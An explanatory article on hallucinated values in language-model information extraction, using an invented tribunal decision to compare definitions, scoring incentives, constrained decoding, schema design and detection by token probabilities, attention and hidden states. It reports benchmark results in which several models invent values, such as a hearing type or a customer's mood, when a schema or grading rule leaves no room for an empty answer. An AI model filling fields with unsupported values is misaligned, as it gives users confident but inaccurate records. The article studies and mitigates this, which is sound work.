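# Hallucination in information extraction with language models, and how to tie extracted values to their source documents

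## What extraction is and what counts as a hallucinated value

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into named fields with values. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a news story about an airline raising its fares becomes a small record: lead airline United Airlines, amount $6, effective date 2006-10-26, follower American Airlines. The list of fields to fill, with the type of value each may hold, is called the schema. The usual tool is now a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. The user gives it a document and a schema, and it writes out the values. Sometimes it writes a value that the document does not contain or does not support. Researchers call this hallucination, but they define the word in different ways, and the differences matter to anyone who must show where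 each value came from.

Take an invented tribunal decision, which reads in full:

> Heard at Toronto on 17 January 2012. Decision 3 February 2012. Panel member A. Moreau. Counsel for the claimant J. Burrow.

The schema has five fields: hearing date, decision date, panel member, hearing type (in person or virtual) and interpreter. The text contains the first three but nothing about the hearing type or an interpreter, so a correct record has two dates, one name and two empty fields.

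### Labelling words and writing them

Older extraction systems label words already in the text. In sequence labelling, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it, the program assigns one label to every input word, so the output is as long as the input. The standard scheme puts B on the word that begins a name, I on the words that continue it and O on everything else. On the tribunal decision, a labeller for panel members should put B on "A.", I on "Moreau" and O on the rest. The value "A. Moreau" is then words 14 and 15 of the document.

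Such a system makes plenty of mistakes, such as missing Moreau or putting the panel-member label on Burrow. But it cannot return a name or number that is missing from its input, because it produces only labels. It also cannot produce "2012-01-17", which appears nowhere in the decision. Rewriting a value in a standard form, called normalisation, takes a second component, which for dates is usually a set of hand-written rules.

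A generative model produces new text. Call the document X, the instructions P and the output Y, a sequence of m tokens (words or pieces of words). Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, write the probability of the whole output as a product:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X, P) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the document, the instructions and everything the model has written so far, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The document only influences these probabilities. It usually makes the right continuations much more likely than others, but the model can still generate any token in its vocabulary, which is far larger than the set of words in X. It generates "Moreau" because that name is very probable at that point, but it could also generate the less probable "Morrow".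 Neither name comes with a position in the document.

Early generative systems kept track of where values appeared in the text by having the model copy out the sentence. The system in *Structured Prediction as Translation between Augmented Natural Languages* (2021) repeats its input with the names marked up, and an alignment algorithm then matches the marked words to words in the original. In *GPT-NER*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3, an early large language model, to copy each sentence and put special marks around the names. They avoided the older format of one label per word because GPT-3 had trouble producing as many labels as there were words, especially in long sentences. Copying takes little computation for one sentence but a lot for a hundred-page contract, even when only a dozen fields are needed. Asking for the values alone avoids the copying but doesn't give their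 positions.

This is most awkward with a hosted model, which the user reaches only through a provider's interface. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), whose *SafePassage* system checks extracted values against their source, call a hosted model "black-box" when it gives the user no logits, gradients or attention weights. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Gradients measure how a small change in the model's internal numbers would change its output, and attention weights set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the computation at a given step. The user of a black-box model sees only the document, the instructions and the returned text, and can resend the request with or without changes. The user cannot see how probable "17" was compared with "11", or which part of the document contributed most to the answer. Any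 link between a value and a place in the document has to come from the returned text and from comparing it with the document.

### Five errors in one small record

Suppose that the panel member's first name really is Anne, as anyone could confirm on the tribunal's website. A model could then go wrong on the decision in at least these ways:

| Output | What went wrong | Hallucinated value? |
|---|---|---|
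| Hearing type: in person | Invented; the text contains nothing on the point | Yes |
| Decision date: 2012-02-13 | Misread; the 3 became 13 | Yes |
| Panel member: J. Burrow | Real string under the wrong field | Yes |
| Panel member: Anne Moreau | True, but "Anne" is absent from the text | Yes |
| Decision date: empty | Omission | No |

The last column uses a broad definition, in which an extracted value is hallucinated if it is absent from the source document or the document does not support it, even if the value is true.

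Everyone counts the first row as hallucination. Models have long been prone to this error. In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested the models of that time on nine datasets and found a strong tendency to extract something from samples that contained nothing to extract.

Papers differ on whether the errors in the second and third rows count as hallucinations. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 PDF documents with hand-made reference answers, separates hallucination (a value absent from the source) from accuracy errors (a value extracted wrongly), and its scoring records a hallucination only where the reference answer is empty. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of document images, makes a similar distinction. It classes a tax of 2.32 read as 4.32 as a perception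 failure, and a net total entered under "gross amount" as an error of field interpretation. It reserves "hallucinated" for cases like an address that appears nowhere in the image. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), which tests tools that collect band gaps (an electronic property of materials) from research papers, also reserves the word for data extracted where none was present. It has separate error classes for numbers that are not band gaps and for values swapped between two materials.

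Other researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. Wang and colleagues applied it when GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", although the string appears in the text. The instructions that Barrow and colleagues wrote for their grading model include a case almost identical to Burrow's, in which the output lists a man as the judge, the passage calls him the claimant, and the correct verdict is hallucination.

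Under the ExtractBench scoring rule, only one of the four "yes" rows counts as a hallucination. The same outputs could therefore have a hallucination rate four times as high under a broader definition, so published rates are hard to compare without checking what each study counted. Narrow definitions make sense for people who build models, since misreading a digit and filling an empty field need different fixes. But for someone who has to vouch for the record, 13 February and Burrow are as indefensible as "in person". Noting the kind of error is still useful, because searching the decision would expose "13 February", which does not appear there, but not "J. Burrow", which does.

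With scanned documents, the misreading can happen before the model sees any text. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a page image into characters, may read the 3 as 13. The model then copies the wrong date accurately, and a search of the OCR text finds it. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from noisy documents, reports this pattern on receipts, where corrupted dates and amounts appeared under the correct field. The source is the page, so the date is a hallucinated value even though the model did not cause the error.

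*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any information that a reader cannot verify against the source text. The "Anne Moreau" row meets this definition, though people resist the label because the value is correct. One news summary in the paper's collection gives first names to two footballers, Platt and Thomson, whom the article mentions only by surname, and the paper counts two errors. This strict definition is also useful in extraction. The first name is right here because the tribunal has only one A. Moreau. If it had two, the model might supply the wrong first name, and a reader could not detect the error from the document.

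Checkers also miss additions that are true. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models, including GPT-4o, to find the inconsistencies in summaries. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.67 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. One of the models' two main weaknesses was accepting statements that were correct but missing from the source. People also miss inconsistencies. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked consistent, 128 turned out to contain one.

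An omission leaves no value to trace, so it is not a hallucinated value. Omissions still need their own count, because a system that discards everything doubtful can bring hallucinated values close to zero while returning records with many empty fields.

A value missing from the reference answer is a hallucination only if the document does not support it either. *From Pixels to Pairs* cautions that extra fields in a model's output may be genuine document content that the annotators' scheme left out, so it does not treat its scores as hallucination rates.

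### Where inference ends and invention begins

The airline record at the start of this section contains the date 2006-10-26, where the article has "Thursday". In Jurafsky and Martin's account, a field may hold text copied from the document or something inferred from it by further processing. A value therefore does not count as absent from the document just because a string search fails to find it. Ji and colleagues call a value faithful if it can be located in the document's OCR text, which suits the part of their benchmark where every requested value appears explicitly on the page. Applied literally to the tribunal decision, this test would reject 2012-01-17 and accept Burrow. Their own results also show the test's limits, since models with similar faithfulness rates differed widely in accuracy.

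A more useful test is whether a reader with only the document, the field's definition and any written conversion rule would arrive at this value and no other.

Full dates are easy to support. A fixed rule converts "17 January 2012" to 2012-01-17, and the value is supported if one passage plus the rule gives exactly that result. If the model swaps the day and month in the decision date and returns 2012-03-02 instead of 2012-02-03, the value is hallucinated, although every digit in it comes from the text. Relative dates need two passages. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "last week" in an article dated 2 July 2007 resolves to week 26 of that year, so the support includes both the phrase and the article's date. Some expressions are ambiguous even with both passages. "The weekend" can mean the one just past or the one coming, depending on the tense of the verb.

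Normalisation must not add precision. "October 2007" does not support 2007-10-01, and Barrow and colleagues use a schema that makes the month and day optional for dates. They prompt the model for the raw string beside the normalised value, and for the raw string alone when the text is incomplete or ambiguous. Dropping a qualifier also adds precision. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* counts it as an error when a value loses its "~", so that about 1.45 electronvolts in the source paper becomes exactly 1.45 in the output.

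Categories are harder to check. If the decision had contained "the claimant appeared by video link", it would support the value "virtual" without using the word, because the wording excludes the alternative. "Heard at Toronto" does not establish that the hearing was in person, because the panel could have sat in Toronto while the claimant joined by video. An in-person hearing was more likely in 2012, but that inference comes from knowledge about tribunals, not from the document. Barrow and colleagues found real examples of this problem in Canadian refugee decisions. One model returned "Private" for a hearing and gave the words "date(s) of hearing" as its evidence. Another output was "Canada", based on "refugee protection division". They list both as bad grounding, although the second is certainly true and a Canadian lawyer would make the inference at once.

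A lawyer might fairly object that this is too strict, and that "heard at" followed by a city is a conventional way to record an in-person hearing. If so, the field's definition should say that "heard at [city]" means in person unless the text mentions video. The decision then supports "in person", and a reviewer can see and dispute the rule. Without the rule, two careful readers may disagree. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had to drop 181 examples because their annotators could not determine whether a suggested inconsistency was real.

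Entering "None" in the interpreter field would be a smaller error. It looks like an empty answer, but it means that no interpreter attended, which the text does not support either, so the field should stay empty.

Computed values need support for every input. If we added a field for the number of days between hearing and decision, its correct value would be 17, and a reviewer would need to see both dates and repeat the subtraction. The text also happens to contain "17" as the day of the hearing, so the value would pass a string search for the wrong reason. A total must also include every relevant amount. If a longer decision awarded costs of $400 in one paragraph and $250 in another, $650 is supported only if there is no third award. Quoting the two paragraphs cannot establish that, so someone has to search the rest of the document. It is usually simpler to have the model extract the separate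 amounts and to add them in ordinary code. The arithmetic is then reliable, and the remaining risk is that the model missed an award.

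## How the output form leads models to invent values

The tribunal decision contains nothing about whether the hearing was in person or virtual, yet a model may well return "in person". This is partly because of how developers train and grade models, and partly because of what the models have learned about hearings in general. A user of a hosted model can't control either of these, but does write the schema, and some schemas don't allow an empty answer even when it is correct.

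### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes abstains, so developers who use such scores to train or select models push those models towards guessing, whether or not they mean to.

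Giving credit for a correct blank weakens this incentive without removing it. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), at the extraction-software company LlamaIndex, give such credit in their benchmark *ExtractBench*, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues. If the document leaves a field blank, a null (the standard marker for an empty value) is correct and any value is a hallucination. If the document gives a value, a null and a wrong value count as equally bad. Suppose a model assigns probability b to the field being blank and q to its best candidate value. A null then scores b on average and the candidate scores q, so guessing scores higher whenever q is larger than b. With b = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the guess has the higher average score, although it is wrong 60% of the time. If each wrong value also lost a point, the guess would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2,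 below the null's 0.3. This second rule is closer to the position of someone who has to vouch for the record.

Some measures for tuning extraction systems reward any filled field. Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, compared 16 ways of selecting passages from 300 corporate sustainability reports for a small model to read. Their completeness measure, how often the model returned an answer of the right general form, ranged from 49% to 73%. They note that a confident wrong number counts as complete. They then had three other models check 30 answers from the recommended setting against the reports. The checkers reached a consensus on 25, judging 10 incorrect, 6 correct, 3 partly correct and 6 impossible to verify from the selected passages. The sample is small and no person checked it, but a team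 tuning its system on completeness alone would have missed the 10 incorrect answers.

There is less direct evidence about training. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) suggests that developers train models to treat following a schema as a hard rule and abstaining as a soft preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. This is plausible, but the experiments record only outputs and cannot confirm it. Models do differ in their willingness to guess. In a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about 86% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on about 36%. However, this test concerns what models remember, not what they read in a document.

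### Where the plausible value comes from

Training also shapes what the model guesses. A model that has read many legal documents has probably met far more in-person hearings from 2012 than virtual ones, so "in person" is the more likely continuation even when the decision gives no evidence either way. One of Usman's test inputs is a support ticket marked high priority, with three earlier contacts and a call that nobody transcribed. GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated". Customers in that situation often are, but the ticket contains no evidence of this customer's mood.

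Other invented values are copied from elsewhere on the page. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. In one of their examples, a statement of medical claims gives each claim a status, such as "APPROVES" or "DENIES", but leaves the status of each service line blank. The commercial service Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank field. A small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name. A search of the document would find both strings, as with J. Burrow in the panel-member field.

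### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode in which the output has to fit the user's schema. The output is usually JSON, a text format that writes a record as field names and values inside braces. The technique behind these modes is constrained decoding, which limits the model at each step to text that fits the schema. It works like this:

1. Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point. For a simple pattern such as a date, the grammar can be a finite-state machine, which is a table of states with the characters that each one permits. Nested records need a pushdown automaton, which also keeps track of the brackets still open.
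2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a schema.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, moves the grammar to its next state and returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

If A is the set of permitted tokens at step i, the new probability of a permitted token is

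$$p'(y_i) = \frac{p(y_i)}{\sum_{v \in A} p(v)}$$

and every other token has probability zero.

Suppose that the schema permits only "in person" and "virtual" as hearing types, and that each value is a single token. Without the schema, the model might assign 90% probability to null, 7% to "in person", 1% to "virtual" and 2% to everything else (these numbers are invented). Step 3 removes everything except the two permitted values. The probability of "in person" then rises to 0.07 / 0.08, or 87.5%, and nothing in the finished record shows that null was originally by far the most probable answer.

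Constrained decoding therefore guarantees a value's format but not its accuracy. The wrong decision date, 2012-02-13, fits a date pattern as well as the right one. On the *Structured Output Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the vendor Interfaze, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were accurate and 46.9% of its records were fully correct. These errors may not all be invented values, since misreading or overlooking a value also lowers the score.

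OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its guide to Structured Outputs, its name for the feature. It promises that the model will not omit a required field or return a value outside a fixed list, but warns that the model tries to fill in the schema whatever the input, and may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. The tribunal decision is a milder case because it matches most of the schema but has no information for two fields. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values when the input does not fit. This works only if the schema permits empty values, because step 3 removes anything the schema does not permit, regardless of the prompt.

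This mistake is easy to make with optional fields. Ordinary JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, lets a program leave an optional field out. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be present, so to imitate an optional field, the developer has to allow null as one of its types. A developer who adapts an existing schema by marking every field as required, but forgets to add null, forces the model to supply a value where it could previously have left the field out. The guide's example of extracting data from research papers has four required fields (title, authors, abstract and keywords), none of them nullable. That is reasonable for papers, which nearly always have a title and authors, but it is a poor template for the tribunal decision.

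Strict formats can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested schemas that the prompt describes and a program checks afterwards. One rule required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity named after its street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the name but breaks the rule. Verma notes that "building_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, but it adds a word. Constrained decoding would have blocked the initial 8 and forced the model to add something similar. Similarly, a field that accepts only full dates forces the model to supply a day when the document gives just "October 2007".

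### The same question in prose and in a form

In *PhantomFill*, published in July 2026, Usman tested how much the output form matters by changing only the form of the answer. The main inputs were 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, so any description of what people were saying had to be invented. Models answered in prose, in JSON with an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null) for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no escape value. In these runs, the prompt described the JSON format but nothing enforced it, so a model could still refuse. Code scored the JSON answers, and another model judged the prose, agreeing with a second judge on 93% of cases.

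Usman ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four hosted ones. The table lists the hosted models first and gives the percentage of trials in which each model invented an answer, mostly out of 40:

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
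| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The output form had the most striking effect on GPT-5.5, which invented an answer in 1 of 40 prose trials and in all 40 trials with required fields. It never invented one when an escape value was available.

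The rest of the table gives weaker support to Usman's more general claim that the form itself causes hallucination. Six of the nine open-weight models already invented an answer in at least 92% of prose trials, so the form could not raise their rates much. Sonnet did slightly worse in prose than in JSON. Haiku scored zero in the last column because it broke the format in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. These replies are honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as a crash.

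Only GPT-5.5 and Opus used the escape value reliably. Usman reran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding so that they couldn't refuse in prose. Without an escape value, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials, as expected, since the grammar didn't allow an empty sentiment. With an escape value, they still invented answers in every trial, although the grammar allowed "insufficient_evidence". Across about 200 trials, none of the five used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, and nine of those came from one model. Usman concludes that the models were declining to use the option where it would have meant giving no answer. The counts don't establish a motive, but they show that adding null to a schema may achieve nothing with a small model.

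Telling the models not to infer sentiment cut invention from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though Usman ran only ten trials per model.

The type of field also mattered. In a second set of inputs, 20 support tickets with untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented the required customer quotation, because that field accepted free text and it could write "no quote available". The three Claude models invented nothing on these tickets in any form, even though Sonnet had described a nonexistent crowd 90% of the time. When the transcript was present, all four hosted models filled in every field correctly. A rate measured on one kind of field therefore does not carry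 over to another, and none of Usman's fields is a date, a name or an amount. But the hearing type resembles the sentiment field, since both offer a short fixed list.

### When the schema itself fails

In February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues also tested the providers' structured modes on documents where most fields did have answers. They used 35 documents with five schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Their scoring treats a field as present if it has a value, null if it is explicitly empty, and missing if it does not appear in the output. A missing field counts as an omission if the reference answer has a value for it.

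A strict schema requires the model to output every field. If the model overlooks the decision date, it has to write null or a wrong date, and a null there looks the same as the null it writes for the interpreter when the decision never mentions one.

Most failures in this benchmark were invalid output rather than invented values. Six models made 210 attempts with the schema in the prompt, and 107 (51%) produced valid JSON. Of the other 103, 41 were empty responses, 31 had a stray comma that made the JSON unreadable, 20 exceeded a provider's limit on PDF pages, and 11 exceeded a limit on input or output length. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the providers' structured output modes, only 77 attempts (37%) were valid, even though constrained decoding should at least have prevented the comma errors.

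Nearly all of that fall came from one schema. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, and all three rejected the 31-field schema for résumés, which took its valid outputs from 26 to zero. The other four schemas together went from 81 valid outputs to 77. The 369-field schema for company filings largely determines the accuracy figures because it accounts for 84% of all field evaluations, and no model produced valid output for it in either mode. With the schema in the prompt, models filled 4.6% of all fields correctly, or 28.0% excluding company filings.

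Structured mode had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87% to 70% on credit agreements, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may interfere with reading the document. But GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 6% to 51% on research papers, so this explanation cannot apply in every case.

Tests of newer models show that the size limit now depends heavily on the model and the software around it, though they use different documents and scoring, so their results do not directly update the 51% and 37%. In the July 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent (a model that can run programs and revise its output) returned a record for all 370 documents, including tax returns with more than 1,300 fields. Gemini 3.5 Flash, called directly, returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields. *ExtractBench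 Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November many systems scored above 95% on most older benchmarks. It adds 100 deliberately hard documents, and the best system, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of them without error. A common mistake was to misapply a rule printed in the document. LlamaIndex sells one of the products it ranks in both benchmarks.

### Three ways to write the tribunal schema

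The simplest version of the hearing-type field is required and offers two values:

```json
"hearing_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["in person", "virtual"]}
```

For the tribunal decision, any value that fits this field is hallucinated. The interpreter field is less risky if it accepts any text, since the model can write "not mentioned". But the model may also write "None", which the decision does not support. Required fields are sensible for facts, such as the decision date, that someone has checked appear in every document of the type.

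The second version also accepts null:

```json
"hearing_type": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["in person", "virtual", null]}
```

In standard JSON Schema, a value must match both the field's type and any fixed list of allowed values, so null must appear in both. OpenAI's example of a nullable field with a fixed list omits null from the list, so it is worth testing that the model can return null. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that gives feedback on essays, similarly requires every field in its schema but lets the excerpt fields be null, so that the model need not attach a question to a passage when none fits.

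Nullable fields trade some hallucinated values for omissions. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 decisions do not state the hearing type. If the field is required, a full set of valid records contains at least 400 hallucinated values, however good the model is. If it is nullable, a model that wrongly fills one blank in ten and overlooks one stated type in twenty will produce 40 hallucinated values and 30 omissions. The records then contain 390 nulls, and one in 13 of these is for a decision that does state the hearing type. These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on the model and the field. The reported check on Usman's tickets with transcripts used required fields, so it does not show how often a model would leave out a value that is there.

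The third version adds a status:

```json
"hearing_type": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["stated", "not stated"]},
    "value": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["in person", "virtual", null]}
  },
  "required": ["status", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the tribunal decision, the correct output is "not stated" with a null value. The status makes an empty field an explicit claim about the document that a reviewer can check. However, a model that overlooks a value will also write "not stated", so the status doesn't show whether the value is really absent. A third status, "unclear", could cover wording such as "Heard at Toronto" when the field's definition doesn't settle whether it counts, if somebody has time to read those cases. Adding statuses makes the output longer and gives the model another easy way to decline,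 so omissions may rise further.

The schema should put the status field before the value field. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, and each token depends on the text before it. If the value comes first, a model that has already written "in person" is likely to give "stated" as the status.

This version also permits contradictions, such as "not stated" with the value "in person". A stricter schema could rule them out by allowing only "stated" with a real value or "not stated" with null, but a model that wrote "stated" by mistake would then have to invent a value. It is safer to permit the contradictions and have ordinary code send those records to a reviewer.

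For fields that documents often leave blank, the third version is usually worth the extra output. The field's description should also specify how to interpret "Heard at Toronto". Some models fill in a value no matter how the schema offers the empty option, so the user should first run the schema on a few dozen decisions that are known not to state the hearing type and count how many of the outputs contain one.

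## What hosted models withhold and whether it would help

A finished record looks the same whether the model found "in person" in the document or guessed it. While generating the record, the model also computes token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states, which are long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers have tried to use all three to detect hallucinated values, with mixed results. The main hosted models now return little or none of this information.

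### Token probabilities

Interfaces that return token probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. A probability of 0.9 appears as about −0.105, and a probability of 1 as 0.

A value often spans several tokens, so a checker has to combine their probabilities into one score. Multiplying them penalises long values, and averaging can hide a single doubtful token. Suppose a model writes the wrong decision date, 2012-02-13, as three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55. The average is 0.84, although the model was close to undecided about the day. A stricter checker takes the minimum and flags the value if it falls below a chosen threshold $p_u$:

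$$p_{\min} = \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n), \qquad \text{flag the value if } p_{\min} < p_u$$

Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tested this rule on Argentine court rulings about traffic accidents. Their system selected the most relevant segments of a ruling, then had a model extract the percentages of physical and psychological disability and the compensation for each. When the selected segments did not contain a value, the right answer was an empty field, but LLaMA-2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, tended to supply a value anyway. Its accuracy was 19.4 percentage points lower with automatically selected segments than with perfect ones.

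To measure this error directly, they gave the models only segments without the requested value, about as many as 30 rulings would produce, so any value a model returned was hallucinated. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) cut the 7B model's hallucination rate by about 48 percentage points. It cut the rate of the ten times larger LLaMA-2 70B by only about 8 points, because that model seldom made the error before fine-tuning.

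The probability threshold was much less successful. Vargas and colleagues found no value of $p_u$ that separated right extractions from wrong ones. Some correct extractions contained a token with a very low probability, and some wrong ones had high probabilities throughout. The test set was small, at 120 samples from 30 rulings, and they give no figure for how well the probabilities ranked the extractions. The result rules out a clean cut-off for these models, but the probabilities might still help in choosing which values to send to a reviewer, such as the lowest-scoring tenth.

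Both kinds of failure are to be expected because a token probability measures the model's confidence in a particular wording. A supported value can score low if it can be written in several good ways. For the panel member, a model might divide its probability among "A. Moreau", "Moreau" and "Moreau, A.", and whichever it writes will look doubtful. An unsupported value can score high because of what the model learned in training. Gumaan (2025) makes the general point in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a model may assign a high raw probability to a guess that merely fits a learned pattern. The schema can also inflate the score. In the earlier constrained decoding example, "in person" rose from 7% to 87.5% only because the schema didn't permit null.

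A better test of grounding compares the probability of a value v with and without the document:

$$\Delta = \log p(v \mid X, P) - \log p(v \mid P)$$

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a metric called ConSens that uses a similar contrast. If a model gives "in person" a probability of 0.6 without the tribunal decision and 0.7 with it, the document has contributed little, and Δ is 0.15. But "J. Burrow" as panel member would get a high score, because hardly any model would produce that name without the document, and even a modest probability with it is a large increase. The misread date would also get a high score. The contrast can expose values that come from outside the document, but not values that the model took from the document and got wrong. It also requires the probability of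 the same text under two inputs, which an interface can't supply if it returns logprobs only for text the model generates.

### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every new token, each head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from them in those proportions. If the heads put a lot of weight on "3 February 2012" while the model writes the decision date, that suggests where the date came from.

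Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, turned this idea into a checker for summaries of medical text. It works as follows:

1. Split the source document into sentences.
2. For each generated token t, average the attention weights over all layers and heads. This gives one weight $\bar{a}_t(i)$ for each source token i.
3. Add up these weights within each source sentence S and take the largest total:

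$$c_t = \max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} \bar{a}_t(i)$$

4. Cite every source sentence that has the largest total for at least a set share of the tokens in a generated sentence. Combine the $c_t$ values of those tokens, for example by taking their mean, into a groundedness score for the generated sentence.

A low score means that the model spread its attention thinly and no source sentence stood out.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 3,265 doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports with two open-weight models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and the medical HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label which source sentences supported each generated sentence and whether the support was complete, and checked 100 of its labels by hand.

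Using attention to find the relevant passage produced citations with F1 scores of 88 to 97 out of 100 on text-only inputs. When the models had to name their own sources, their citations scored 29 to 42, not far above random choice.

It was much less reliable at detecting unsupported sentences. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

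| Score | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, mean of $c_t$ | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Attention, maximum | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| Attention, median | 0.763 | 0.476 |
| Attention, minimum | 0.752 | 0.451 |
| Text similarity | 0.764 | 0.697 |

Anyone with the document and the output can compute the text-similarity score, since it uses no internal information from the model. A small separate model converts every sentence into a vector, and the score is the greatest similarity between the generated sentence and any source sentence. This score matched attention on the medical model and clearly beat it on the general one.

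Yan and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning makes a model's attention more orderly. That may be right, but the two models they compared also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so their results can't isolate the effect of the medical training.

They also tried withholding the sentences with the lowest scores. Of the 3,000 sentences HuatuoGPT wrote, 1,150 were not fully supported. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. By my arithmetic, that removed about 490 sentences without full support and about 110 with it, and left about 660 without full support in the output. When they withheld 60% of the output, about one in five of the remaining sentences still lacked full support.

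Finding the right passage also did not guarantee a correct sentence. Even when attention identified HuatuoGPT's sources exactly, only 63% of the sentences were fully supported. The same would probably happen with "J. Burrow" in the panel-member field. A model that copies the name is likely to attend closely to where it appears, so the value would look well grounded.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these replacements were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had constructed them for one example at a time instead of training a model to produce them. They also argued that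 a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

Large models also call for caution because, after the first layer, the numbers at a word's position already mix in information from earlier words, so weight on "Toronto" may partly reflect "Heard". Yan and colleagues call their own method correlational. These limits matter little if attention only suggests a passage for someone to read, but they matter a lot if people rely on a high score instead of reading the passage.

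### Hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, which encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. LLaMA-2 7B produces 32 hidden states per token, one for each of its 32 layers, and each contains 4,096 numbers.

One way to use hidden states is to match the answer to the source. Phukan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for questions about a supplied text. For an answer token with hidden state $h_t$ and a source token with hidden state $h_i$, a checker can compute their cosine similarity:

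$$\text{sim}(t, i) = \frac{h_t \cdot h_i}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

The source tokens with the highest similarity are the likely origin of the answer. The method is meant for answers that copy wording from the source, so it suits "A. Moreau" better than the 17 days between hearing and decision, which match no single source token.

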